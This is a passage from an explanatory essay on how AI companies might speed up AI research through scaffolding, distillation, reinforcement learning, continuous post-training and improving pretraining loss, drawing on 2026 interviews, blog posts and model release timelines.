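These gains are large for a day's training, but they apply to particular tasks and don't simply multiply when techniques are combined. For example, a model that has learned to use a calculator gains little from a second technique that also fixes its arithmetic.

### More copies, with better tools

A company can use better scaffolding as soon as someone has written and tested it. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, gave an example in a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. A model that needs to change a large codebase can launch many copies of itself to read different parts of the code, then combine what they find. He thinks an AI can learn as much this way in an hour as a human would in a few weeks, but that its understanding then levels off well below that of someone who has worked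 on the code for two years.

Tools help more if the model has practised using them. Epoch AI found that AI progress sped up on three of the four measures it examined around the time of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The exception was a coding test that gives the model five attempts and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on those conditions. Some of the apparent gain from tools may therefore come from post-training, and adding new scaffolding to an old model wouldn't reproduce that part.

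Developers can also make the same model run faster or with less computing power, so the same chips can run more AI researchers, or faster ones. Some of this engineering now takes days. In a company video transcribed in part by Willison (2026), Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown says that getting Claude to run on a new type of chip used to take dozens of engineers months of work. Anthropic's Mythos model did it for AMD's chips in three days, almost without human help.

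The extra researchers still have to share the chips for experiments. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt guessed that a company with automated research might use a fifth of its compute to run AI workers, three-fifths for experiments and a fifth for training. If each worker needed a tenth as much compute, the company could run ten times as many. It could instead keep the same number and move the spare chips to experiments, but that would raise experiment compute by only 30%. Even if the workers needed no compute at all, the increase would be only a third.

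Nathan Lambert, who works on post-training, doubts that large numbers of automated researchers would help much. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that copies of similar models tend to come up with similar ideas, and that few people could find useful work for 300 agents a day. If AIs managed the agents, finding them work would presumably stop being a problem, but their ideas might still be similar. Lambert also expects the time needed for experiments to remain a bottleneck.

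### Further training of the same model

Distillation means training a smaller model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. The student is usually slightly less capable than its teacher, so distillation mostly gives a company AI researchers that are cheaper to run. To get smarter ones, the company can let the teacher think about each problem for a long time and then train a model to reach the same answers quickly.

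Post-training has also become easier to experiment with. In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, Lambert explains that AI-written training data is cheaper than human data and much faster to collect, though it only worked once models reached roughly GPT-4's level. But in *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert estimates that over 90% of the challenge of post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially if the model mustn't get worse at other things. A quick fine-tune that helps with one research task is therefore not enough to make a model a better all-round researcher.

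The largest measured gains come from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of that 22-point difference came from reinforcement learning. The best models have lately gained 16.6 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. If the two models' scores are on the same scale as that index, 22 points is about sixteen months of progress.

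Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The post attributes nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, to post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found something similar among 19 open-weight (downloadable) reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's capability score from its release date and the loss of its base model (the model as it stood after pretraining). At a given loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the rate at which the best open-weight models improved overall.

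However, two models with the same pretraining loss may come from different pretraining runs, since the developer may have trained a new base model on different data or with a cheaper design. Some of the open models may also have learned from stronger ones. A company working from one base model could therefore probably sustain less than half the usual pace of improvement.

The gains might also run out. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge, post-training as letting it access that knowledge, and the software around it as letting it apply that knowledge. If that's right, more post-training on the same base model will eventually help little, because the model will already be able to access most of its knowledge.

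Progress so far looks more like a faster steady pace than a feedback loop. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's rate of progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Neither company has had a second speed-up. nostalgebraist suspects that both speed-ups came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later.

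Greenblatt argues that developers could probably have got interesting mathematical results out of GPT-3, a 2020 model, by using reinforcement learning on its written reasoning, but nobody had yet worked out the details. Today's base models may have similar abilities that nobody knows how to bring out, and automated researchers could look for them without waiting for a new pretraining run.

### Training that never ends

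The fictional company in *AI 2027* post-trains its model Agent-2 almost continuously on a growing collection of video games, coding challenges and research tasks. Every day the company switches to a new version, trained on data that the previous version generated the day before. In January 2027, Agent-2 triples the company's rate of algorithmic progress, whereas the latest version of Agent-1 could only double it. Agent-2 keeps improving after that.

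Greenblatt describes how a real company might do something like this. Suppose an AI doing research runs an experiment and finds a method that works. The company could turn the experiment into a new training task, or train the AI directly on the record of how it found the method. Ordinary research would then supply some of the training data.

Continuous training would weaken the main objection to long pretraining runs, which is that the AI researchers don't improve until the run ends. By Ivanov's estimate, they could improve at half the usual rate at most, so they would make up to six weeks' worth of progress during a three-month run.

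Some improvements would still have to wait for a new model. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models using the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given performance 12-fold (about 3.6 software doublings), and better model designs and training methods reduced it 3.7-fold (about 1.9 doublings). A company can train an existing model further on better data, though the model may benefit less than one trained on that data from the start. Changing an existing model's structure is much harder.

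The experiments used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, a tiny fraction of the compute used in a leading training run. Some new designs help more in larger runs, so the share of progress that requires training a new model from scratch could be higher at the frontier.

### Post-training has its own delays

In its simplest form, reinforcement learning has to wait for the model to finish a task before it can learn from the result. So

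shortest duration = number of updates × time per attempt

With 1,000 updates, the attempts add up to three and a half days if each takes five minutes, and to eleven months if each takes eight hours, which is longer than any pretraining run in Epoch AI's sample. These numbers are illustrative, but the problem is likely to arise in AI research, where many tasks involve training something. In one of Greenblatt's examples, the AI trains a small model on eight H100 chips, so every attempt includes a short training run.

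Developers can work around this by rewarding partial progress, learning from attempts by older versions of the model, or training on short tasks and hoping the skills carry over to long ones. Greenblatt expects this to work fairly well. He adds that AI research suits it because researchers can see when they are halfway to a goal, such as reaching a given loss twice as fast. Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, is more doubtful about jobs like running a business or negotiating a trade deal, which are hard to turn into a training exercise.

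Someone also has to make the training tasks. Patel thinks progress since GPT-3 has depended heavily on a multibillion-dollar industry that turns expert judgment into training data, and that without it, improving GPT-3.5 at coding would have been very hard. Greenblatt replies that training tasks have improved since 2024 mainly because developers know better which ones they want and because AIs now do much of the building. Greenblatt also guesses that companies spend ten to twenty times as much on compute as on data. Patel replies that a small share of spending can still be essential, since the economy would stop without oil even though oil is only 1.5% of GDP.

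Patel is right that a small share of spending can still be essential. How much this limits takeoff depends on whether AIs could take over the human experts' work. In AI research, they could probably do much of it, because the company can watch its AIs do the real job and build tasks around whatever they get wrong. This would be harder in fields where the company has little access to the work.

The Forethought paper on data shortages identifies two further delays. Much of today's best training data comes from human experts or from things they made, such as complex software. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to create better data from scratch, which takes more thinking and more compute. AIs may also struggle to use their own inventions. They learned about the Transformer, the design behind current language models, from millions of blog posts, tutorials and code samples, and none of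 these would exist for a replacement. AI researchers would have to write the examples themselves, and might at first be worse at using the new design than the old one. Forethought still expects progress to accelerate.

### What the 2026 releases show

New models now come out faster than companies could pretrain them one after another. By Epoch AI's dates, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026 and GPT-5.4 Pro four weeks later. GPT-6 Astra was out by 6 September and GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November, when Willison was comparing it with Anthropic's Fable 5.2. But Anthropic had released Fable 5 in June, so it had about five months between versions, enough for a full pretraining run.

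OpenAI's release dates can't establish that it is mostly doing post-training. Companies can run several stages of development at once, and OpenAI already has an unreleased model with a lower pretraining loss than GPT-6.2. Companies also hold finished models back. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, Anthropic's employees had Mythos in February, but the public didn't get it until about June. That delay is as long as a large training run. At least some of the new versions also rely on better pretraining, since the loss of OpenAI's base models began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

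Greenblatt thinks companies have kept models smaller than they otherwise would, accepting some loss of performance so that they can train more often and learn from each attempt. Greenblatt's evidence is that the price per million tokens of output rose only from about $30 for GPT-4 to about $50 for Mythos, despite three years of growth in compute. This is weak evidence, because prices also depend on chips and profit margins. But it suggests that a company in a hurry could train a smaller new model instead of choosing between a full run and none.

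### Pretraining is getting better too

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that methods other than pretraining mostly harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining. To support the case for tracking that intelligence, Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5.

Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and gives "chocolate" some probability *p*. The loss for that word is −ln *p*, which is 0.69 if *p* is one-half and 1.39 if *p* is one-quarter. The model's overall loss is the average over all the tokens in the test.

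The sevenfold speed-up that Cotra and Denain found began in February 2026. Until then, the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code fell by 0.022 a year, and since then it has fallen by 0.156 a year. This means that the typical probability the models assigned to the correct token rose by 2% a year before the speed-up and has risen by 17% a year since.

It isn't clear how much this has improved capabilities. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet* (2026), a Swedish news report, says that the speed-up ranges from fourfold to tenfold depending on how one fits the trend, and that two broad capability indexes show no matching break. Researchers at the evaluation group METR suggest that models also differ in how well they use long answers, and that using them better can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes. Anthropic's loss also seems to have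 fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) gives the company's figures and notes that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage.

The figures also don't show that training runs have become shorter. Two runs a year that each reduce the loss by 0.078 give the same annual trend as four that each reduce it by 0.039. A company can get a bigger reduction per run from more chips, better algorithms or better data, without changing the run's length. gw infers that five to six months separated two of OpenAI's recent base models, which fits two runs a year better than four.

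The faster pretraining improves, the more a company gives up by staying on an old base model. A company that relied on post-training for six months in 2024 gave up very little, because OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat. In late 2026 it would give up much more, at least as measured by loss. So even if post-training could sustain a takeoff for a while, companies would have a strong reason to keep starting new training runs.

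Companies might act differently if they agreed to hold pretraining back. Pachocki has proposed common limits on loss and other measures, which companies would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. Ivanov estimates that a limit on loss would at most halve the pace of progress, if the results for open models hold for the leading companies. The slowdown might be smaller, because companies would have more reason to look for gains in reinforcement learning.
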